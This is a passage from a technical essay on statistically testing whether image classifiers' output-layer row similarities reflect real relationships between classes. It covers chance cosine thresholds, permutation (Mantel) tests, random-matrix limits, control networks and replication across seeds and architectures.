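An ordinary significance test of the groups is circular, because the clustering chose them for being far apart. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi correct for this and calculate a valid p-value for each join. Their null hypothesis is that all members of the joined groups are noisy copies of one vector. That hypothesis suits repeated measurements better than rows, because the rows for leopard and tiger must differ however closely related the two classes are. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, use simulated data to test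 the splits in turn while controlling the chance of any false positive. Their examples are also measurements, of gene expression in tumours.

A tree can also hide real relationships, because it puts each class in only one place. *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues, 2020) clustered the 2,622 classes of a face recognition network, one per celebrity, by how their logits varied together. The tree first split the celebrities into men and women. People who usually wore glasses were similar to each other, but the tree scattered them over many branches. A second clustering method that allows overlapping groups recovered them. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that several orderings of the same matrix are plausible, and recommend trying more than one linkage rule.

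The blog post on ResNet-50 passes the full square distance matrix to SciPy's `linkage` function, which expects either a list of pairwise distances or a table of points. The function therefore treats each row of the matrix as a point, and it groups classes that have similar distances to all the other classes rather than classes with similar output-layer rows. The post's clusters of mushrooms and big game may well be real, but the heights in its tree are not distances between output-layer rows. SciPy's `squareform` function converts the matrix to the right format.

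### Groups in t-SNE and UMAP plots

Nearly equidistant rows can produce almost any t-SNE plot, as the first section explained. Adding a single point can also change the plot greatly. In one experiment, Bergam and colleagues took high-dimensional data with two real clusters and added one point at the centre, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. If rows are centred but not scaled to length 1, a class with a very short row would lie near the centre too. Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from the rest, so the plot may place an unusual class inside a group.

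UMAP, a similar method, doesn't avoid these problems. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) ran it repeatedly on the same data with the same default settings and got different plots, some with visual artefacts. Bergam and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof that any method for drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents the neighbours in almost all datasets. A plot can suggest which classes to look at, but the evidence should come from C.

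### How large a cosine chance can produce

The simplest null model gives every row a random direction, independent of the others. If we rotate the space so that one row points along the first axis, its cosine with another row of length 1 is the other row's first coordinate. The squares of that row's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For ResNet-50, where d is 2,048, this is 0.022.

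A cosine of 0.044, two standard deviations above zero, would be fairly unusual for one pair chosen in advance. But among 499,500 random pairs, about 11,000 would have a cosine at least that high, and a typical class would have a cosine of about 0.07 with its nearest neighbour.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the distribution of the smallest angle among many random vectors. For 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns, their formula gives a median of 0.103 for the largest cosine, and a 5% chance that it exceeds 0.114. About 0.11 is therefore the most that chance is likely to produce anywhere in the matrix. The threshold is higher when there are fewer dimensions:

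| Rows | Dimensions | Standard deviation | Typical largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,280 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 0.044 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 512 | 0.044 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.44 |

The last line matters even for wide networks, because trained rows can use far fewer dimensions than there are features. A cosine of 0.3 between two unrelated classes would then be unremarkable. A rough estimate of the number of dimensions in use is

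(Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴

where the s_i are the singular values of the centred matrix. This correction has a drawback, since real groups of classes also concentrate the rows in fewer directions. Using it can therefore hide some real relationships, and it makes sense to report both thresholds.

These thresholds also help in interpreting published curves. *Finer-CAM* (2025) trained linear classifiers for three datasets on features from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. For each class, it sorted the similarities to all other classes from highest to lowest, then averaged the sorted lists. The average similarity was low, but each class was very similar to a few others. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because the first entry in each sorted list is a maximum and would be positive even for random rows. It is therefore more useful to compare the first entry with the nearest-neighbour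 value expected by chance.

### The effect of a shared vector

If the rows still contain a common vector, nearly every pair can exceed the threshold. Suppose each row is the sum of a random vector of length 1 and the same vector of length r. The typical cosine between two rows is then

r² / (1 + r²)

With r = 0.5, it is 0.2, so almost all pairs are above 0.11 even though the rows contain no information about the classes. With r = 1, it is 0.5.

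When the individual parts of the rows have equal lengths and are perpendicular to the shared vector, the vector raises all the cosines between rows according to the same linear formula. Bersch and colleagues standardise the off-diagonal values of each matrix by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which completely removes the shared vector's effect in this simple case.

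In practice, the lengths differ. If the rows share a vector of length 0.5, two otherwise unrelated rows have a cosine of 0.2 when their individual parts have length 1, and 0.5 when those parts have length 0.5. Standardising the matrix afterwards doesn't remove this difference, so the rows of rare classes may look like a group. Centring the rows before computing the cosines avoids the problem.

### The permutation test

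A cosine of 0.3 between two rows may be well above chance without showing that the matrix as a whole follows a particular idea of which classes are alike. Testing that requires a second K by K matrix, the reference matrix, which expresses the idea. It could contain WordNet distances between the classes, or a 1 for two classes in the same superclass and a 0 for any other pair. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* describes using a 0/1 matrix in the same way to test whether genetic distances between microbes depend on their habitat.

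The obvious statistic is the correlation between the two matrices over all pairs, but its ordinary p-value is wrong because the pairs are not independent. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* explains, for brain recordings, that each item affects the similarity of every pair that includes it. In a network with 1,000 classes, one unusual row affects 999 pairs.

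The resulting error can be very large. Suppose some rows have slightly higher cosines with all other rows, some classes are slightly closer to all other classes in the reference matrix, and these two tendencies are unrelated. If they account for most of the variation in the matrices, the correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√1000, or 0.032. The ordinary formula treats the 499,500 pairs as independent and gives 0.0014. By that formula, a correlation of 0.03 would seem to be 21 standard errors from zero, although values that large often occur by chance.

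The permutation test avoids this by shuffling classes instead of pairs. Nathan Mantel introduced it in 1967 to find clusters of cancer cases in space and time, so it is also called the Mantel test. It has four steps:

1. Compute the correlation between C and the reference matrix over all pairs.
2. Shuffle the class names of one matrix, moving its rows and columns together.
3. Compute the correlation again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
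4. Add 1 to the number of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the original, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This is the p-value.

Shuffling the rows and columns together keeps each matrix internally consistent. An unusual row stays unusual but is assigned to a different class. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

In the four-class example from the previous section, the cosine near the end of training is −0.16 between leopard and tiger and between fire engine and school bus, and −0.42 between each cat and each vehicle. The average within the correct groups is 0.26 higher than the average between them. For the other two ways of dividing the classes into pairs, the average within groups is 0.13 lower than the average between groups. The correct grouping has the largest difference, but its p-value is 1/3 because there are only three possible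 groupings.

The number of distinct groupings also limits the test for CIFAR-10, which has six animals and four vehicles. Ten names can be shuffled in 3,628,800 ways, but many of these differ only by exchanging animals with animals or vehicles with vehicles, which leaves 210 different groupings. So p cannot fall below 1/210, or 0.0048, however many shuffles the computer performs. With so few groupings, it is better to calculate all 210 correlations. Some programs count only shuffles with a strictly higher correlation, and would report p = 0 if the correct grouping fits best.

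In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) use the same test to compare similarity matrices from brains and computer models. They say it needs at least seven items, since six allow only 720 orders, and their software requires 20. This is a reasonable minimum for classes too. A test on CIFAR-10 can support a division into animals and vehicles, but hardly anything finer.

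### Which correlation, and which null hypothesis

Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations, because there is usually no reason to expect a linear relationship between the two matrices. The choice of rank correlation matters when the reference matrix has many ties, as a 0/1 superclass matrix does. In simulated data, Spearman's correlation was higher for two simple category models than for the detailed model that had generated the data, while Kendall's τ_A was higher for the detailed model. τ_A is the number of pairs of values that are in the same order in both matrices, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is slower to compute, so Spearman's correlation is more convenient if there are few ties.

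A permutation test can show that C is related to a reference matrix, but not that it is more closely related to one reference than to another, because shuffling simulates classes with no relationship to either. To compare two references, Nili and colleagues use a bootstrap, drawing classes at random with replacement and recalculating both correlations each time. The calculation should leave out pairs made of two copies of the same class, which would have a cosine of 1. Nili and colleagues report that this basic bootstrap is slightly too optimistic. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* develops related methods for drawing conclusions about items outside the sample, which for an output layer would mean other classes.

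A more serious problem is that the Mantel test finds relationships too often when both matrices have a structure of their own. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each changed gradually across a map, like temperature and soil type. A valid test at the 5% level should find a relationship in 5% of such cases. When the variables were strongly structured, the Mantel test found a relationship in 25% to 40% of cases with 50 places, and in up to 55% with 200 places. Shuffling destroys the gradual change in one of the variables, so the shuffled correlations vary less than correlations between two variables that both change gradually.

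Many properties of classes change gradually across the class hierarchy, as spatial data do across a map. For example, similar animals often live in similar places, so their photographs have similar backgrounds. They may also have similar numbers of training images. A permutation test could therefore exaggerate the evidence that row similarities follow the backgrounds. The partial Mantel test, which first uses regression to remove the effect of a third matrix, is meant to correct this. Guillot and Rousset found that its error rates were nearly as high as those of the simple Mantel test, because the regression left most of the structure in place.

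They consider the simple test suitable for testing whether a single variable has any structure across a fixed map, provided that the variable behaves the same way everywhere. For an output layer, the corresponding question is whether the rows are related to the class hierarchy at all. A low p-value then indicates that some relationship exists, but not that the hierarchy describes it best.

### When one broad split explains everything

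A strong overall correlation can come from a single division, such as animals against artefacts. For example, a network might have 500 classes of each kind, with an average cosine of 0.05 between two classes of the same kind and −0.05 between two of different kinds, and random variation of 0.022 around these averages. The same division might account for 70% of the variance in the reference matrix, and finer relationships for the rest.

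The correlation between the two matrices is then about 0.77, and a permutation test would give the lowest possible p-value. But the rows contain no information about which animals are alike, so a poodle's row is no closer to a beagle's than to a lizard's.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar problem in comparing whole networks. In small networks trained to compute two features of varying difficulty, one feature could influence the similarity matrix much more than the other, so the comparison can be misleading about what the networks compute. Statistical significance is also a low standard. Nili and colleagues simulated data with a strong division between living and non-living things, and all but one of the candidate models were significantly related to the data, although several of the correlations were very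 small.

To test for finer relationships, one can repeat the permutation test within superclasses:

1. Keep only the pairs in which both classes belong to the same superclass.
2. In both matrices, subtract from each pair the average for its superclass.
3. Correlate the remaining values over all superclasses together.
4. Shuffle the class names within each superclass only, and repeat the calculation.

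In the example, this correlation would be close to zero. The reference matrix must contain differences within superclasses, so a 0/1 matrix of the same superclasses won't work.

In CIFAR-100, only 200 of the 4,950 pairs, or 4%, pair two classes from the same superclass. They hardly affect the overall correlation, so they need a separate test. Each of the 20 superclasses has five classes, which can be ordered in only 120 ways, too few for a useful test of one superclass alone. A pooled test avoids this problem because shuffling the classes within all 20 superclasses at once gives far more combinations.

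The correlation within superclasses is usually lower than the overall one, even when the rows contain finer relationships, because similarities vary less within a group. A drop from 0.77 to 0.3 therefore does not indicate a problem. Comparing 0.3 with the values after shuffling shows whether it is higher than expected by chance.

ImageNet allows this test at several levels, for example among animals, then among dogs, then among terriers. The level at which the agreement disappears is more informative than a single correlation across all classes. Malashin and colleagues used random superclasses of equal size, which are a related control for the effect of group size on accuracy.

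### Limits on the singular values

The singular values of W offer a test that requires neither class names nor a reference matrix. If all the entries of a K by d matrix are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the matrix is large, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Nearly all of them lie between

σ(√d − √K) and σ(√d + √K)

For K = 1,000 and d = 2,048, the limits are 13.6σ and 76.9σ. PyTorch's default starting weights have σ = 0.0128 at this size, so the singular values should lie between about 0.17 and 0.98 before training.

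*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applied this theory to trained networks and treated violations of it as very strong evidence of non-random structure. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) found in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* that most singular values in the trained layers they studied still behaved like those of a random matrix. A few were larger than any in the untrained network, and these seemed to hold the learned information. The amount of structure differs between layers. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) found that 73% of the singular values in one layer of a vision transformer, and 99.73% in another, fitted the distribution expected of a random matrix.

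How well the test detects a group of similar rows depends on the size of the group. Suppose all the rows are random except for m of them, which have the same expected cosine with each other. Random-matrix theory gives the cosine at which the group produces a singular value above the upper limit, √(K/d) / (m − 1):

| Classes in the group | Cosine needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
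| 100 | 0.007 |

A pair with a cosine of 0.5 is far above the chance threshold of 0.11 but produces no singular value outside the limits. A group of 100 classes with cosines of 0.01 would produce an outlying singular value, even though cosines that small would not stand out individually against a standard deviation of 0.022. The two tests are therefore worth using together.

An outlying singular value shows only that the entries are not independent random numbers of equal size. A vector shared by all the rows is enough to produce one, so the rows should be centred first. Centring makes one singular value exactly zero, which can be ignored. Outliers can also come from rows of very different lengths or columns of very different sizes, and the differences between columns may reflect only the scales of the features.

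A simple way to account for column size is to shuffle the 1,000 weights within each column separately and recalculate the singular values. This preserves the size of every column but destroys any similarity between rows. If an original singular value is larger than any from many such shuffles, column size alone probably doesn't explain it. Each singular value has a matching singular vector with one entry per class, and one can sort the classes by these entries to see what the value represents. If animals are at one end and artefacts at the other, the value probably reflects the broad split between them.

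A network may have learned something even if the values are inside the limits. Thamm and colleagues trained a network so that its weights barely changed. The singular values of the layer they examined were almost the same as before training, but the network still got 50.4% of CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training. The learned change was too small to see next to the starting weights. Analysing the difference between the final and starting matrices is therefore better if the starting weights are available.

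Most of these results come from hidden layers with hundreds of rows. The output layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten singular values, too few to compare with a distribution.

### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

Formulas for random matrices leave out many details of a real network. Two controls include more of them.

The first is an untrained network with the same architecture and the same kind of starting weights. Running the whole analysis on it mostly checks the method, as with the fixed random rows described earlier. Its rows are random, so the largest cosine should be close to the predicted value and the correlation with any reference matrix close to zero.

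The result is different for measures based on features, because leopards and tigers look alike and their class means may already be similar in an untrained network. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found some similarity between the features of untrained and trained networks. Comparing against an untrained network is therefore more important when analyzing class means than when analyzing rows.

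The second control is a network trained on shuffled labels. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the training images, then trains as usual. This breaks the connection between labels and images but keeps the architecture, loss, optimiser and number of images per class, so groups among the resulting rows can't come from relationships between the classes. The control is especially useful for detecting artefacts that random matrices don't reproduce, such as the shared vector left by AdamW or the similar rows of rare classes.

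The shuffle has to reassign labels image by image. Giving all the leopard images the label "teapot" and all the teapot images the label "leopard" would change only the names, and the network would learn the same relationships as before.

Large networks can memorise random labels, but this usually takes longer than fitting real labels, and data augmentation may prevent it. Row lengths and neural collapse both depend on the training error, so a network that has not fitted its shuffled labels is a poor control for one that has fitted the real labels. The control should reach a training loss similar to the real-label network's, if necessary with augmentation switched off in both.

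Training a second network on ImageNet takes a lot of compute. A test that needs less keeps the trained features fixed and fits only a new output layer to shuffled labels. It can show whether the optimiser or the class counts create groups among the rows, but not what happens when the features adapt too. With 1.28 million images and 2,048 features, the new layer can't memorise the labels, so the test provides little evidence about collapse.

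## Repeating the measurement on other networks

A permutation test can show that the row similarities of one network follow a class hierarchy more closely than expected by chance, but not whether tiger would still be the closest class to leopard after another training run. Checking that requires at least one more network and a way to compare the two.

### Why to compare similarities instead of weights

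A row of ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights and a row of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768, so the two leopard rows don't even have the same number of entries. Between two ResNet-50s with different starting weights the numbers match, but feature 17 may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in the other. Suppose network B is a copy of network A with its three features in a different order:

| Class | Row in network A | Row in network B |
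|---|---|---|
| leopard | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 1) |
| tiger | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 3, 0) |

The cosine between the two networks' leopard rows is only 0.3, although the networks make identical predictions. Within each network, the cosine between the leopard and tiger rows is 0.9. Rotating the feature space doesn't change the cosines within a network, and any two networks with the same classes have row similarity matrices of the same size.

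Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) made this argument for the feature vectors of images in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, and it applies equally to rows. They also show why a comparison shouldn't ignore all invertible linear maps of the features, even though such maps can leave the predictions unchanged. They prove that a measure that ignores them all gives the same score to every representation with at least as many dimensions as items. Canonical correlation analysis, a common method of this kind, would find perfect agreement between the 1,000 rows of any two ResNet-50s, even untrained ones. With 768 features, the average squared canonical correlation between two sets of random rows would still be about 0.77.

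The cosines avoid this problem, but they depend on the scale of each feature, which training leaves partly arbitrary. Low agreement between two networks may therefore reflect different feature scales, so the comparison is worth repeating with the covariance-weighted similarity S, using the same images for both networks.

### Three measures of agreement

Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, correlates the off-diagonal entries of two similarity matrices. For rows, the calculation is the same as in the comparison with WordNet, except that the second matrix comes from another network. The correlation averages zero when the class names of one matrix are shuffled, so it is easy to interpret and a sensible default.

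Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works directly on the centred rows. If W̃₁ and W̃₂ are the matrices of two networks, with classes in the same order, then

CKA = ‖W̃₁ᵀ W̃₂‖² / (‖W̃₁ᵀ W̃₁‖ ‖W̃₂ᵀ W̃₂‖)

This score equals the cosine between the two K by K matrices of dot products, W̃₁W̃₁ᵀ and W̃₂W̃₂ᵀ, each written out as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the two networks can have different numbers of features, and that rotating the features or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score.

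CKA includes the diagonal, which causes trouble when there are few classes and many features. Two sets of independent random rows with d features each have a CKA of about d/(d + K):

| Classes | Features | CKA of random rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 512 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 2,048 | 0.67 |

A CKA of 0.9 between two CIFAR-10 classifiers is therefore no evidence of agreement. Neural collapse has a similar effect, because any two simplex frames have a CKA of exactly 1.

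In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that the same inflation affects comparisons of feature vectors and makes wide networks look more alike than narrow ones. They use a permutation test to find a threshold that few shuffled scores exceed. They set scores below the threshold to 0 and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement is still 1. For example, if the threshold were 0.68, a linear rescaling would turn a CKA of 0.75 into 0.22. This method gives no credit for a match between two simplex frames, because every shuffle also scores 1.

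Neighbour overlap is a simpler measure. It is the fraction of a class's k nearest classes that are the same in both networks, averaged over all classes. The overlap expected by chance is k/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes, regardless of the number of features. With 1,000 classes and k = 15, that is 1.5%. The overlap ignores how close the neighbours are and how they are ranked, so it can be high even when the correlation is modest.

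### Networks that differ only in their random seed

The least demanding test is to retrain the same network from different starting weights. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, did this ten times with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The images, their order and all other settings stayed the same, and test accuracy varied only between 84.4% and 85.9%.

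"Individual differences among deep neural network models" compares networks trained from different random starting weights, using their responses to images rather than the rows of the output layer. Each network was shown 1,000 test images, and the distances between its responses to every pair of images were computed at each layer. The squared correlation between two networks' distances, called representational consistency, was high in the first layer and fell with depth, to 44% in the last. It fell by a similar amount when the networks had the same starting weights but were trained on entirely different photographs of the same ten classes.

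The average positions of the classes were far more stable. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the 100 images of each class and compared the distances between the ten averages, consistency in the last layer was 88%. Averaging alone explains some of this, because averages over randomly chosen groups of images had a consistency of 14% to 81%. The networks differed mostly in how they arranged the images within a class.

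This suggests that measurements on rows may also repeat across networks, since rows tend to follow the class means, but the evidence is indirect. The last layer of this network has one channel per class, so its averages are more like average class scores than like the class means of a typical classifier. Ten classes also form only 45 pairs, and a shared division into animals and vehicles could account for much of the 88%.

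Subtracting the average activation over all images slightly raised the consistency of cosine and correlation distances, which is another reason to centre. Consistency was highest after the first epoch and fell as training went on, so comparisons should use networks at the same stage of training.

More recent work suggests that some pairs of classes stay neighbours much more consistently than others. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two features each, so the classes had to line up around a circle. Automobile was next to truck, and cat next to dog, in all ten networks. Airplane was next to bird in only five, and frog came between them in four others.

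If ten classes are placed on a circle at random, a given pair is adjacent with probability 2/9. It is almost impossible for a pair to be adjacent in all ten networks by chance, but about two of the 45 pairs should be adjacent in at least five. Airplanes and birds are adjacent in five. A researcher who had only one of those five networks might have concluded that the two classes are similar because both appear against the sky. That may be true, but adjacency in half the networks is weak evidence for it.

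Nielsen and colleagues also explain how accurate networks can disagree. If two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every image, and their rows and features span the whole feature space, an invertible linear map connects their features. Almost equal probabilities don't guarantee even an approximately linear relation. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of artificial networks with two features in which the classes had different neighbours, then lengthened the rows. The average divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 at length 3 to 0.0001 at length 18, but the features of the two networks remained almost completely uncorrelated. Long rows give nearly all the probability to the correct class, so which wrong class comes second has little effect on the divergence.

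Placing the classes on a circle exaggerates the problem for an ordinary classifier, because each class then has only two neighbours. A network with hundreds of features can place cat near dog, deer and frog at once. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks agreed better with each other.

Which random element of training changes between runs matters little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained 4,000 networks that differed only in their starting weights, and their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points. When the order of the images and the random augmentations also varied, the standard deviation was 0.160. In short training runs, slightly changing a single starting weight changed about 7% of the network's predictions.

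Two runs may differ even with every seed fixed, because many graphics-card operations are not exactly repeatable. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) notes that no seed controls this variation, but users can turn it off in the library it tested, which makes training about 15% slower. A rerun with the same seeds is a poor replication because both networks start from the same weights and keep traces of them after training.

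### One distance from ten ImageNet classifiers

Bersch and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that row similarities recur across architectures. They used five vision transformers, two ResNets, two EfficientNets and a DenseNet, all pretrained on ImageNet. They converted the cosines between rows into distances, averaged the ten standardised matrices and rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1.

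In the combined matrix, the 15 classes closest to hen are mostly birds, those closest to holster include weapons, and those closest to coral reef are sea creatures. Similar groups appear in the separate matrices of ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3, though the order of neighbours within a group varies. The heat maps and neighbour lists for three classes are convincing evidence of broad groups but give little indication of how well the matrices agree overall.

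Averaging the networks' matrices removes noise efficiently. If each matrix were the sum of a shared part and independent noise with the same variance, the matrices of two networks would have a correlation of 0.5, and the average of ten matrices would have a correlation of 0.95 with the shared part. But averaging doesn't remove artefacts that the networks have in common, because they are included in the shared part. The ten networks are also less varied than their number suggests, since two of them are versions of ViT-B/16 that differ in image resolution.

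According to Gröger and colleagues, feature vectors from vision and language models give similar sets of neighbours, but most of the apparent agreement on overall geometry disappears after their correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that this compares neighbour relations at small scale with exact distances at large scale. It found that relations agree at both scales, and that agreement weakens at both as the comparison demands more exact distances. In both papers, exact distances are the least reproducible part. This suggests that, for rows, a statement such as "tiger is among the 15 classes closest to leopard" is more reliable than one about the precise cosine.

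### Predicting the accuracy of other networks

Bersch and colleagues then tested whether the combined distance predicts anything about recognition. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from which they had erased the original object. For example, they might replace a hen with another bird, which is close to hen in the combined matrix, or with a piece of furniture, which is distant. They made 953,862 of these composites from 260 backgrounds and 918 object classes, and had 35 networks classify the pasted object.

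Every network did worse as the distance between the object's class and the background's original class grew. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 closest, depending on the network, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

Controlling for the position and size of the pasted objects left the slope almost unchanged, as did controlling for the average difficulty of each background. Controlling for the difficulty of each cutout reduced the typical slope by about a third, so part of the decline occurs because harder cutouts appear more often at large distances. With all these controls, the average decline was still 9.9 points.

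Accuracy fell with distance on average across the 260 backgrounds, but for 76 of them it tended to rise. These were more often indoor or street scenes than natural ones, perhaps because a living room can plausibly contain many kinds of object.

Eight of the 35 networks also contributed their rows to the combined distance, so their results could be circular. However, the decline also appeared in the other networks. It averaged 15.4 points for those eight, 17.2 for six other ResNets and EfficientNets, and 13.3 for 21 networks from families that contributed no rows.

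A related check compared the decline along a network's own row distances with the decline along those of the other contributors. For seven of the eight networks, the difference averaged only 0.3 points. The exception was ResNet-101, with a decline of 24.3 points along its own distances and 10.9 along the others. Its distances also gave an average decline of 20.5 points for the other 34 networks. The class order from its rows therefore predicts errors unusually well across networks, which could not have been learned by examining ResNet-101 alone.

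Bersch and colleagues also computed distances from three vision transformers that had learned their features without labels (DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE). They kept the features fixed and fitted a new output layer, or probe, to each network using ImageNet labels. The table shows how well each set of distances correlates with the original combination, and how far the average accuracy of the 35 networks falls along that set. A negative fall means that accuracy rises.

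| Source of the distances | Correlation with the original | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classifiers combined | 1.00 | 14.5 |
| DINOv1 probe | 0.25 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 probe | 0.24 | 10.2 |
| MAE probe | 0.56 | 12.5 |
| Three probes combined | 0.50 | 12.0 |
| Best-matching images, DINOv2 features | 0.43 | −2.2 |

All three probes reproduce the decline. The measure in the last line is the similarity between the images of two classes, computed without an output layer, and with it accuracy falls and then recovers. WordNet distances give a similar U-shaped curve. With distances between the class names in CLIP's text model, average accuracy also falls, then rises above its starting value. Bersch and colleagues conclude that the decline depends on what distinguishes classes visually, which an output layer learns, and that not every sensible measure of how classes are related will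 produce it.

This reading is reasonable, but the correlations deserve more attention than the declines. The DINOv2 probe classified 81% of held-out images correctly, but its distances had a correlation of only 0.24 with the original ones. The combination of classifiers and the probe must share something that affects recognition, probably the broad groups, but differ in most of the detail. Some of the difference may be avoidable, because the method doesn't centre the rows and the researchers trained the probes with AdamW, which can leave a large average row.

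### What agreement can't rule out

If two networks give the same result, the cause is something they share. It may be a real relationship between the classes, but the networks usually also share their training images, including the backgrounds, their labels and much of their architecture, and any of these could explain the result.

The ten combined classifiers and the probes all learned from ImageNet, and DINOv1 and MAE had also learned their features from ImageNet images. If most of its leopard and tiger photographs came from zoos, all these networks could learn to associate both classes with fences. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* acknowledges the same limit in its study of what vision models have in common, since its models had a shared "visual diet". In a preliminary check, it compared networks trained on different kinds of image, such as objects, faces and places, and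 still found some strongly shared dimensions. *Redesigning the classification layer by randomizing the class representation vectors* (2020) found similar rows for visually similar classes on STL-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, including boy and girl, and apple and orange. The tendency is therefore not limited to one dataset, though the similarity of a particular pair might be.

Backgrounds are a serious concern because networks can use them to recognise objects. Bersch and colleagues showed six networks images with the objects erased, and the networks named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. Across all 35 networks, about 25% of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one, compared with 2.9% after shuffling the class labels. So sea creatures may have similar rows partly because they appear in front of water. The composites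 can't separate this from similarity between the objects themselves. If two classes have similar rows because they share a habitat, an object from one should be easier to recognise in front of the other's background.

Label errors can produce the same kind of agreement between networks. Suppose 5% of the images labelled "jaguar" show leopards. These images move the jaguar row towards leopard features in every network trained on them. Training with more seeds or architectures won't reveal the mistake, but correcting a sample of the labels and retraining might.

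Weight banding, the horizontal stripes mentioned at the start, shows how architecture can do this. The stripes are in the last convolutional layer, not the output layer. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021) reports them in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19.

AlexNet has no such stripes and lacks global average pooling, but it differs from the other networks in many ways, so that comparison only suggested a cause. Petrov and colleagues therefore built a simple network that reliably had stripes and changed one thing at a time. When they removed global average pooling, the stripes disappeared. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. Pooling discards position, so the network probably preserves some information about vertical position before pooling, because the top and bottom of a photograph differ more than its left and right.

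They repeated both changes in the three standard networks. Rotation had the expected effect in all three, but removing the pooling did not remove the stripes from VGG19. The pattern thus depends on the combination of the architecture and the images. When they averaged over horizontal positions only, the stripes disappeared from the last convolutional layer and appeared in an earlier one, so a pattern missing from one layer may have moved to another.

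### Designing your own training runs

The same approach works for a pattern in the rows, such as a group of similar classes or a high correlation with WordNet. Start with a baseline recipe and change one part of it at a time:

| What to change | For example | If the pattern disappears or changes greatly |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | New starting weights and image order | It was probably an accident of one run |
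| Optimiser | Adam or SGD instead of AdamW | Check the centring first, then suspect the optimiser |
| Weight decay | Ten times stronger and ten times weaker | Stronger decay may have removed leftover starting weights or brought the rows closer to equal angles |
| Loss | A separate sigmoid per class, or no label smoothing | It depends on how the loss treats the wrong classes |
| Pooling | No global average pooling | It depends on how the network handles position |
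| Data sample | Two halves with no images in common | It depends on particular photographs or labels |

If the pattern persists after a change, the explanation tested by that change becomes less likely, but the others remain. A pattern that persists through the first five changes could still come entirely from the training images. Splitting the data helps test whether individual photographs or mislabelled images cause the pattern, but both halves will contain the same typical backgrounds and systematic labelling mistakes. Testing whether backgrounds cause it requires different images, such as objects pasted onto random scenes.

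The seed runs should come first because they show how much agreement to expect when nothing important has changed. Five baseline networks give ten pairs to compare, and adding three networks for each of the other five changes brings the total to 20 networks. Training that many is feasible with CIFAR-100 or 100 ImageNet classes. Zhao and colleagues used far more runs, roughly 3,900, to study optimisers.

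Suppose the row similarity matrices of the baseline networks have an average correlation of 0.80 with each other, and those of the AdamW networks have an average correlation of 0.62 with the baseline matrices. To tell whether AdamW changes the underlying pattern, we also need the average correlation among the AdamW networks. If it is 0.79, AdamW reliably produces a different pattern. If it is 0.48, AdamW may only make the rows noisier, because two groups with the same underlying pattern would then have an expected correlation of √(0.80 × 0.48), or about 0.62.

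The data split needs a similar comparison. A network trained on half the images is usually less accurate, so comparing it with the full baseline would mix the effect of lower accuracy with the effect of different training images. A better test is to train several networks on each half and compare agreement within halves to agreement between halves.

It is hard to change only one thing at a time. A new optimiser usually needs a new learning rate, and removing the pooling from Petrov and colleagues' simple network gave its output layer 49 times as many weights, after which the network overfitted. Runs should at least reach a similar training loss, and those that fail to train should be left out, as Zhao and colleagues did when weight decay was too strong. A similar loss does not guarantee similar geometry, however. Two of Zhao and colleagues' networks differed only in momentum (0.7 and 0.9)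 and reached almost exactly the same training loss, but ended at clearly different distances from neural collapse, so momentum should also be recorded for every run.

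## Comparing row similarity with WordNet, language and the network's errors

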